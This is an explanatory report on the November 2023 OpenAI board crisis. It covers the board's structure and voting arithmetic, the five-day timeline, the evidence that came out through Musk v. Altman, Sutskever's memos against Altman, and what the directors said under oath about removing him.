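# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis: how the majority that removed Sam Altman lost its support

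## OpenAI's board and the five days in outline

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors announced that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was leaving. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no example. Four of the six directors had decided to remove him. Over the next four days their interim chief executive turned against the decision, one of the four publicly regretted it, more than 90% of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate partner, offered Altman a job. Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take him back.

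The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever. They formed the board's majority, and all but Sutskever were independent directors who did not work at OpenAI. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout, but they lost the cooperation of nearly everyone else the decision depended on: the interim chief executive, the senior managers, the staff and Microsoft. None of these had a vote on the board, because of how the founders and their successors built the company.

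### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), benefits all of humanity. Computing power and leading researchers were expensive, and donations did not cover the cost. According to the article *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI says that it received only about $130 million of an original $1 billion pledge. So in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI also reserved the right to reinvest all profits until it had achieved AGI, so investors could not be sure when, or whether, they would be paid.

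TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the several companies between the board and the business. The board governed the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and various investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global.

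Microsoft's economic interest was a claim on profits and gave it no seat on the board, although it had pledged $1 billion in 2019, supplied cloud computing through Azure and invested another $10 billion in 2023. During the crisis, Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors needed nobody's consent to fire Altman, including Microsoft's. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology covered only "pre-AGI" systems, and the board decided when AGI had arrived.

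Employees were in a similar position. They held profit interests, which gave them a capped share of profit instead of ordinary stock, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. The independent directors held no equity, so the directors who would decide Altman's future gained nothing from a rise in OpenAI's value, while most of the people who did gain from it could not vote. This was deliberate, to prevent control by investors, but it had a weakness that nobody had tested before November 2023. Microsoft ran the computers and the staff knew how to build the models. If enough of them refused to work with the board's choice of chief executive, the nonprofit would still control the company, but the company would have little left.

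OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business but now holds conventional stock, 26% of the total, and Microsoft holds roughly 27%.

### Six directors and four votes

Three of the six directors in November 2023 were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman. Of the three independent directors, D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The third, Toner, directed strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and had earlier worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*.

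At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, technology investor Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd left during the year, and the remaining six did not agree on replacements.

These departures mattered because the bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, as The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported. An article carried by AIPressRoom adds that the directors could remove any colleague, including the chairman, at any time, with or without cause and without notice. They could do so by written consent, signing a document instead of holding a meeting, and did not have to warn Altman or Brockman beforehand.

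| Board | Directors | Majority | Position of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 9 | 5 | The later board majority has 4 |
| 16 November, before the signing | 6 | 4 | Altman and Brockman opposed, so all 4 others must sign |
| After the removals | 4 | 3 | The board majority has all 4 |
| After Sutskever's switch | 4 | 3 | The independent directors have exactly 3 |

On the nine-member board, the four would have needed one more vote, from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting for a board on which Altman's friends were not so obviously in the majority. Four votes were a majority of the six-member board, but if any one of the four had declined to sign, the count would have been three to three and Altman would have stayed.

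The removals reduced the board from six directors to four, so three votes now made a majority. Altman and Brockman both left the board. The announcement described Brockman only as "stepping down as chairman", but its list of remaining directors omits him. When Sutskever changed sides on 20 November, the three independent directors could still appoint a chief executive, refuse a settlement or add new directors without him. A second defection would have produced a two-two tie, but none occurred. The majority never lost a formal vote, so whatever brought Altman back must have influenced three directors who were still legally free to refuse.

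The same arithmetic could have worked in Altman's favor. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper to which Altman reportedly objected because it could be read as criticism of OpenAI. In a comment on the paper, reproduced in Willison (2023), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which could then have appointed friendly directors and made itself permanent. With Toner gone, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three of five directors. But expelling her took four votes of six, so Altman would have needed D'Angelo or McCauley as well, or else Toner's resignation. The plan also assumed that Sutskever would vote with Altman, but by then Sutskever no longer supported him.

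OpenAI has since changed the threshold too. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) cites an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. According to Schizer, dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. A similar rule would not have saved Altman in 2023, because the board had three non-employees and only two would have had to vote for his removal.

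### The five days in Pacific time

The events took place mostly in San Francisco, but much of the press coverage gives times in Eastern time, three hours ahead. Court exhibits often show no time zone. Some of the disputes about who acted first concern gaps of only a few hours, so converting the times requires care.

The date of the signing is the least well documented, and no hour is available. The announcement is dated 17 November and does not mention an earlier decision, and The Economist reports that the four directors lost confidence in Altman that day. However, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a summary of testimony in the later lawsuit by OpenAI's then chief technology officer, dates the board vote to Thursday 16 November. The summary is weak evidence for the date, but the 16th is consistent with the directors completing a written consent before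 telling anyone.

Altman learned of the decision on a video call at about noon California time on Friday. The announcement came no later than 12:40 pm (3:40 pm Eastern), when Robison (2023) reported it in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*.

Time stamps on news articles can be unreliable, as the coverage of Brockman's resignation shows. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports his resignation and the departure of three senior researchers, but is stamped 17:19 "EDT". The East Coast was no longer on daylight time, and 5:19 pm Eastern would be 2:19 pm Pacific, before Brockman had said anything in public. SiliconANGLE evidently added later news without changing the stamp. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* correctly puts his resignation later on Friday afternoon. Brockman announced it on X, where posts are easier to date because each post's ID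 number encodes the time of posting in UTC, which was eight hours ahead of California that week. The times given to the minute in the table come from these ID numbers.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thu 16 Nov, hour unknown | The board majority signs the written consent |
| Fri 17 Nov, about noon | Altman learns of the dismissal on a video call |
| Fri 17 Nov, by 12:40 pm | OpenAI announces it; Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive |
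| Fri 17 Nov, 4:09 pm | Brockman posts that he is quitting |
| Fri 17 Nov, later | News emerges that three senior researchers are leaving, among them Jakub Pachocki, the director of research |
| Sat 18 Nov, 5:00 pm | A deadline for the board to resign passes without an agreement |
| Sun 19 Nov, daytime | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices |
| Sun 19 Nov, late evening | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch |
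| Sun 19 Nov, 11:53 pm | Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posts that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research team there |
| Mon 20 Nov, 5:15 am | Sutskever posts that he regrets taking part in the board's actions |
| Mon 20 Nov, early morning | The employee letter becomes public, with Sutskever and Murati among the signatories |
| Tue 21 Nov, 10:03 pm | OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return |

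The Saturday deadline, unlike the posts, comes from press reports that weekend based on unnamed sources. According to those reports, the board agreed in principle to resign but let the 5 pm deadline pass, and many employees were ready to quit afterwards. If the reports were right, the directors were already discussing their own departure about 29 hours after the announcement, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job and before the employee letter became public.

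Shear's appointment was the board's last attempt to carry on without Altman, but neither he nor Murati, whom the board majority had chosen to run OpenAI before him, gave it steady support. According to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati championed Altman's reinstatement during her two days in charge, and Shear, who held the post from 19 to 21 November, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

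Nadella's post welcoming Altman is the event people most often misdate. It went up at 2:53 am New York time on Monday, 20 November, and Search Engine Journal's running log lists it under that date. In California it was still Sunday night, only hours after Shear's appointment. Sutskever's post followed five hours and 22 minutes after Nadella's. The employee letter came out at about the same time as Sutskever's post, in the early morning. Its signatories demanded that the board resign and Altman return, and threatened to leave for Microsoft. Over 90% of the staff eventually supported the letter, according to LegalTech News (2024).

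A public post can come well after the decision it announces, and Microsoft was working on the problem before Nadella posted anything. In a court exhibit reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and other executives about what had happened on OpenAI's board. The message's header gives the time as Sunday 19 November, 7:31 AM, without a time zone. If that is Pacific time, Scott wrote it on Sunday morning. If the software that printed the exhibit used UTC, he wrote it at 11:31 pm Pacific time on Saturday. Either way, he wrote it before Shear's appointment and Nadella's post.

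Sources also differ on the date of the agreement. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) dates the announcement to Tuesday, 21 November. Other accounts give 22 November, which was already the date on the East Coast. The deal reinstated Altman as chief executive under a new board whose only member from the old majority was D'Angelo. It came about 105 hours after the first press reports of the dismissal.

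### The lawsuit that produced the evidence

Much of what the public now knows about those 105 hours comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over a separate dispute. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million (an earlier pleading claimed more than $44 million) and left its board in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court, claiming they had abandoned the nonprofit mission. He withdrew that case and filed *Musk v. Altman* on 5 August 2024 in the federal court in Oakland, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard it.

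Musk's 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, alleged that Microsoft and Altman used their positions to force out a majority of the board and install compliant allies. By the time of the trial, Musk's side was also using the dismissal as evidence of Altman's character. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), they argued that the directors who fired Altman had noticed the same deceptive conduct that Musk was complaining of.

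That argument made the events of November 2023 relevant to the case, so each side could demand documents about them from the other before trial, a process known as discovery, and question witnesses under oath in depositions. Such material becomes public when a party attaches it to a court filing or shows it to the jury. According to The Verge, discovery had already brought out emails between Altman and Sutskever and entries from Brockman's diary, and from late April 2026 the trial added more exhibits as it went on. Microsoft was also a defendant, so its internal messages are among them.

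The slant of this evidence depends on its type. An email from the weekend shows what its author was willing to tell its recipients at the time. A deposition records what a witness remembers, here often about two years later, under questioning by lawyers who wanted Altman to look dishonest or by opposing lawyers who wanted the reverse. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asks who requested the supporting screenshots for a memo about Altman. Sutskever answers that it was either D'Angelo or the three independent directors together, but he does not remember which. A dated message would be better evidence on such a question than his testimony. The lawyers also chose the topics, and they were trying to win a case about charitable money, so they had little reason to ask, for example, why a particular engineer signed the employee letter.

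The case was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In October OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide four remaining claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment. It argued, among other things, that Musk had brought the fraud and enrichment claims after the legal deadline, which was three years for most of them. She left that question to a jury. Musk dropped the fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, leaving only charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

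The outcome then depended on when the time limit for suing had begun to run. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI argued that Musk's 2024 suit came too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which by his account removed the caps on profit. The jury heard three weeks of testimony, including hours about Altman's removal and return. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI on this first question, and they did not go on to the others on the verdict form.

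The jury was advisory, so its answer did not bind the judge. Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she cited "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) overstated the result by reporting that the jury cleared OpenAI of breaching the charitable trust. The jurors had answered only the question about the deadline.

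No court has ruled on whether the board was right to fire Altman. A full verdict would not have settled that question either, because the two claims at trial concerned donated money and who had profited from it. A jury could have decided both claims for or against Musk, whatever it thought of the dismissal. The testimony is still useful, but it has no judicial finding attached to it.

Within a day, Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports his argument that the court had never decided the central issue on its merits. The judge's remark about the evidence suggests a difficult appeal, because the date the limitation period ran out was a question of fact in this case, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. No report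 of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI filed an opening brief in the same court in August, but that appeal concerns trade secrets that xAI accuses OpenAI of taking and is unrelated to the events of November 2023.

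## The memos prepared against Altman before the vote

Before the independent directors signed the written consent, Ilya Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo arguing that Sam Altman was dishonest and managed his executives badly. He sent a separate memo about Greg Brockman. Neither became public during the crisis. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025, when lawyers for Musk and for OpenAI questioned him about individual passages.

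### How Sutskever came to write them

Sutskever had complained about Altman to the independent directors before he wrote anything down. He testified that the directors were concerned and then asked him, most likely through D'Angelo, for screenshots to support his complaints. Sutskever thought the appropriate action was "termination".

In his deposition, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not seemed feasible. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports from the trial that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. That is hard to reconcile with a request for screenshots late in the process, unless he had been keeping material on his own initiative. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders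 Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), dates the compiling to autumn 2023. Most likely, he thought and talked about removing Altman for a year or more, then collected the evidence over a much shorter period. Reuters reports that he said at trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

The New Yorker also gives a different length, roughly 70 pages, which covers the material on both Altman and Brockman. The 52 pages cited in the deposition are the Altman memo alone. If the 70 pages contain nothing else, the Brockman memo is about 18 pages long. Much less of it has become public than of the Altman memo. At the deposition, Sutskever said his lawyers had a copy, Musk's lawyer complained that he had never received one, and Sutskever's lawyer answered that Musk's side had never asked for it.

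Sutskever worried that the Altman memo would leak, so he sent it using a form of disappearing email, which the recipient can open only for a limited time. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He thought Murati had probably seen the finished memo, though he could not definitely remember showing it to her. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors. Because of this secrecy, Altman could not answer the memo before the vote, and most of the people named in it had no chance to correct any details.

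### The accusations

On the first page Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of "undermining his execs" and of "pitting his execs against one another". According to Fortune (2026), he confirmed at trial that he had also blamed this conduct for a loss of trust and productivity. He testified that he aimed to paint a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence".

The most discussed item concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. A joint OpenAI-Microsoft deployment safety board (DSB) reviewed models before release. According to Murati, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need DSB review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. Kwon denied having said so, according to *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on an investigation by the Wall Street Journal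 reporter Keach Hagey. Sutskever put the episode under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

That heading describes a false statement about a lawyer's opinion, which is a narrower charge than evading a safety review. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but he realised in hindsight that he did not. Even thezvi, who thinks the board was right to fire Altman, considers the decision to skip the DSB in this case "not crazy" and objects instead to the misstatement. Altman could have lied, or he could have misunderstood something Kwon told him. Sutskever did not check with Kwon, though he was the obvious person to ask.

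Sutskever also accused Altman of telling him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to thezvi's summary, Altman promised each man that he could direct OpenAI's research, and the confusion led to months of lost productivity. Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him, but he was also an injured party, since Pachocki was his rival for the role. A manager who hates refusing people might make such contradictory promises as easily as one who sets out to deceive them, though the damage to the research team would be much the same.

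An older example involved Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic in 2021. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, but he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. The complaint concerns Altman's indecision more than his honesty.

The independent directors also had grounds that did not depend on Sutskever's screenshots. The newsletter article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists several from Hagey's reporting. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors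 were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, from which OpenAI's investors would see no profit. Altman said he did not benefit from it and, according to thezvi, that the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

According to the same account, he also did not tell the board about ChatGPT in advance. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when OpenAI released it, supported this at the trial. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit, but several other former directors could have contradicted her.

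The gravest charge, according to thezvi, arose from the paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of it, but McCauley had said no such thing. The directors could check this among themselves, because Sutskever had heard the remark and McCauley knew what she had said. But Sutskever testified that he himself had thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, had discussed Toner's departure with Altman, and had expressed support for it at least at one point. He also said he had by then been considering Altman's removal for about a year.

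These further grounds match the public announcement better than Sutskever's memo does. OpenAI said that Altman had not been candid with the board, but most of the known examples in the memo concern his treatment of executives. The GPT-4 approvals or the Startup Fund would have illustrated the directors' stated reason better than the quarrel over GPT-4 Turbo.

### Murati as the main source

Sutskever said he got "most or all" of the screenshots from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked him where the claims in a series of passages came from and, for several claims, whom he had checked them with.

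| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Who else could have known | Did Sutskever ask them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the legal view on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati and her screenshots | Jason Kwon | No |
| The start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | Lightcap | No |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially" fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman | No |
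| Altman retaliated subtly when Murati gave him feedback | Murati's screenshots, including her written review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who attended their meetings | No |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | Daniela Amodei | Eddy did not ask |
| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | Sutskever's own experience, at least in part | Pachocki | Eddy did not ask |

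The Y Combinator claim passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever, who wrote it down for the directors. He also named the OpenAI executive Peter Welinder as a witness, but to his knowledge neither he nor any other director spoke to Welinder about these matters. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

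In the memo, Sutskever had suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain people, including the senior researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so and had not discussed it with the other directors. He had evidently written parts of the memo as a starting point for inquiries, so if the directors voted without making them, they treated it more like a finding.

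Eddy represented OpenAI, which Altman runs, and had reason to make the memo look poorly supported. Still, Sutskever largely accepted her point. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". But he did not withdraw the accusations, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI at the time and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so it would have been convenient for him to retract the accusations.

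### What Murati wrote and said herself

Sutskever's failure to check with other people matters less where Murati has confirmed a claim in her own words. The earliest confirmation is a list of complaints about Altman's management that she dated 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out and almost fourteen months before the vote. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* quotes it at length. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn", and that priorities and staff assignments kept changing under pressure from above. She also wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view it did not matter how OpenAI got there. She objected to hearing his concerns from other people, because this undermined the company's leadership. She wanted him to "get informed",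 and to come to her directly when he was unsure how a project was going.

Murati apparently gave the list to Altman himself. She was trying to change how he worked, not to win a board vote, so the list is better evidence than most of Sutskever's memo. It supports the charge that Altman undermined executives much more than the charge that he lied. The passage closest to an accusation of lying complains that he would tell her a team was moving too slowly or failing, but also that he did not really know what was going on and might be wrong. Such conflicting messages are confusing to work with, but they openly admit his uncertainty.

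Her sworn testimony, a recorded deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, was harsher. Khaleej Times reports that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that she said he had at times deceived her and others. Asked whether she had found him candid and truthful by autumn 2023, she replied "Not always", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She answered yes when the lawyers asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had set executives against one another. She said no when asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told the truth about the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo.

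Murati has now supported each part of Sutskever's opening charge under oath, though "not always" candid is a good deal milder than a "consistent pattern of lying". Her testimony makes the claim firsthand, but it does not add a second witness, because she was the original source. Toner testified that the board's conversations with Murati in 2023 had been a significant factor in the decision. A director who heard a complaint from Murati and later read it in Sutskever's memo, with a screenshot attached, could easily have thought that two people had independently reported it.

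Murati testified that her criticisms were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that the two of them had long discussed removing him. She may have discussed it without favouring it, or one of them may remember the conversations in a way that suits later events. Either way, the directors could not safely assume that someone who supplied the evidence would also defend the dismissal.

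### A case made for three directors

The Altman memo is good evidence of what the independent directors had in front of them. It is also relevant to a popular explanation at the time, that the directors acted out of fear of advanced AI or on behalf of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy. The memo's known contents are mostly about honesty and office politics, and safety comes up chiefly in the dispute over the DSB. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, thezvi argues on this basis that ordinary management problems drove the firing. That is a fair reading of the reasons Sutskever wrote down. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had their own reasons, which cannot be established from a memo they did not write.

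The memo is a weaker guide to whether the accusations are true, and its strength varies from item to item. Murati has confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo conversation under oath. She was Sutskever's only source for the claims about Y Combinator and Stripe. Many small incidents make a strong case when different people report them independently, but if one person supplies most of them, her mistakes or resentment can affect the whole collection. OpenAI's law firm, WilmerHale, interviewed Sutskever and others after the vote, but nobody had tested the memo in that way beforehand.

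Sutskever wrote the memo for three readers who had asked for the material, had worked with Altman for years and already shared the concern. He did not write it to persuade staff or Microsoft. An engineer who admired Altman would have wanted to know what Altman said in reply and whether Kwon agreed with Murati's version. The engineer might also have seen any one of these incidents as friction common in a fast-growing company. Fortune reports that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause", only "a pattern of behavior". A pattern has to be shown at some length, which makes it difficult to explain to several hundred alarmed employees on a Friday afternoon.

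Showing it would also have exposed Murati, because anyone who saw the screenshots could have worked out whose messages they were. According to a passage from Hagey's book *The Optimist*, quoted by the blogger manton (2025), the directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence came from her, and they had "banked on" her to calm the employees while they looked for a new chief executive. This made her both a confidential source and the public face of the decision. If she kept her part secret, staff would not hear the reason for the firing from the executive best placed to give it. If she sided with Altman, the directors could not publish her evidence without seeming to attack their own interim chief executive, who might dispute their interpretation. Toner testified that after the firing Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in it. In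 the same post, thezvi calls her refusal to back the directors, combined with their own silence, fatal.

The need to protect Murati explains only part of that silence. In thezvi's reading of Hagey, the directors did not tell even Murati why they had fired Altman, and protecting her cannot explain that, since she already knew what she had given them. Toner could also have described the GPT-4 approvals, and McCauley could have said what words Altman had attributed to her, without using any of Murati's screenshots.

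## What the directors said under oath about the decision and their silence

Three of the four directors who removed Altman have since explained themselves under oath. Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* deposed Toner, McCauley and Sutskever in 2025, and the jury heard Toner and McCauley on video and Sutskever in person in May 2026. No comparable account from D'Angelo has become public. He kept his seat when Altman returned and was still a director at the time of the trial, so he had more reason than the others to stay quiet. Most of the evidence about his role comes from Toner and Sutskever.

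### How the four came to agree

The independent directors had begun to distrust Altman well before October 2023, when Sutskever and Murati confided in them. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reproduces parts of Toner's deposition in which she describes an attempt to remove D'Angelo. She thought D'Angelo had taken his duties more seriously since summer 2022, when OpenAI showed the board GPT-4. In April 2023, Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and asked whether they agreed he should leave.

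The conflict concerned Poe, a product of D'Angelo's company Quora that runs on language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the board had already agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own frontier models, and Quora only used other companies' models. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo before anyone removed him from the board. She later learned that Altman had never tried to solve the communication problem with D'Angelo, and had told him only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who had become more active.

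Brockman described the episode differently at the trial. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, he said he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least excluding him from some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. A competing business is an ordinary reason to worry about a director, even if the board's own rule allowed it. He also said he had supported removing Toner, but gave no reason. Two of the three independent directors therefore had colleagues who wanted them off the board, which gave them firsthand grounds for distrust but also a personal interest in acting first.

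Meanwhile the board could not agree on new members. It considered four people who worked on AI safety (Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra), while Altman, as Toner remembered it, generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. She testified that he had stalled and contributed significantly to the deadlock. If so, his stalling hurt him, because a compromise of one candidate each would have created a board of eight. Dismissing him would then have taken five votes, and the four directors who removed him would have had to win over a newcomer.

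Two disputes about money made matters worse. Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to the election campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board and whom Altman still expected to return as a director. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it was inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. The other dispute was over the OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner testified that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund's conflicts of interest, and that the directors learned who owned it only after D'Angelo emailed the board with questions. Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that Altman repeated at the trial that he had held the fund only temporarily, for tax reasons. Even if that is true, it does not explain why he had not told the board himself.

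After the departures of 2023, the board had the kind of majority Sutskever had been waiting for, one "not obviously friendly with Sam". He testified that he had had little contact with Toner or McCauley that year before he raised Altman's management with Toner. Toner testified that his approach to her was the starting point for the decision, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

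Toner gave her fullest public account of what followed in an interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). In October 2023 two executives, almost certainly Sutskever and Murati, told the independent directors that they could not trust Altman, that he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI and that there was no point in giving him feedback. They also used the phrase "psychological abuse". The directors discussed this intensively for several weeks. Toner said they were already talking seriously about firing Altman in late October, when he allegedly tried to push her off the board over her paper. By her account, the dispute over the paper confirmed their view of him but did not start the discussion.

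McCauley's deposition contains the nearest thing to a list of reasons. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had played a part:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding a safety expert to the board
- his false report that all three GPT-4 enhancements had approval
- his failure to disclose the GPT-4 test in India
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release
- the remark about Toner that he allegedly attributed to McCauley
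- his false account of the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo

She was answering someone else's questions, so the list may be incomplete and its order means little. Four of the incidents involve things that Altman kept from directors or misreported to them. The GPT-4 Turbo episode concerned a statement to Murati, and the foot-dragging was a struggle over control of the board. The ChatGPT complaint is weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI had treated the launch as a low-key research preview of technology that developers could already use. Toner said she was not surprised to learn of it from Twitter because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", which was itself part of her complaint.

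### Why they told almost nobody

Toner told the TED AI Show that the four expected Altman to "pull out all the stops" if he had any inkling of their plans. They told almost no one apart from their lawyers. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman for the same reason.

The fear made sense on such a small board, where Altman needed to win back only one of the four to produce a tie. Sutskever, a co-founder who had recently expressed support for Toner's departure, was a plausible candidate. Secrecy kept the majority together until all four had signed, but it also meant that no one who disagreed with them or knew the staff better could warn them about the reaction. During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read Sutskever a line from a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, which said that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. He denied that, but said he had not expected them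 "to feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgement from someone who had worked at the company for eight years, and almost any senior manager could have corrected it.

The directors received one warning, from Altman. Lopatto and Field report his testimony that he told them on the Friday call that a blog post would throw the company into chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it". The directors answered that it was too late to stop.

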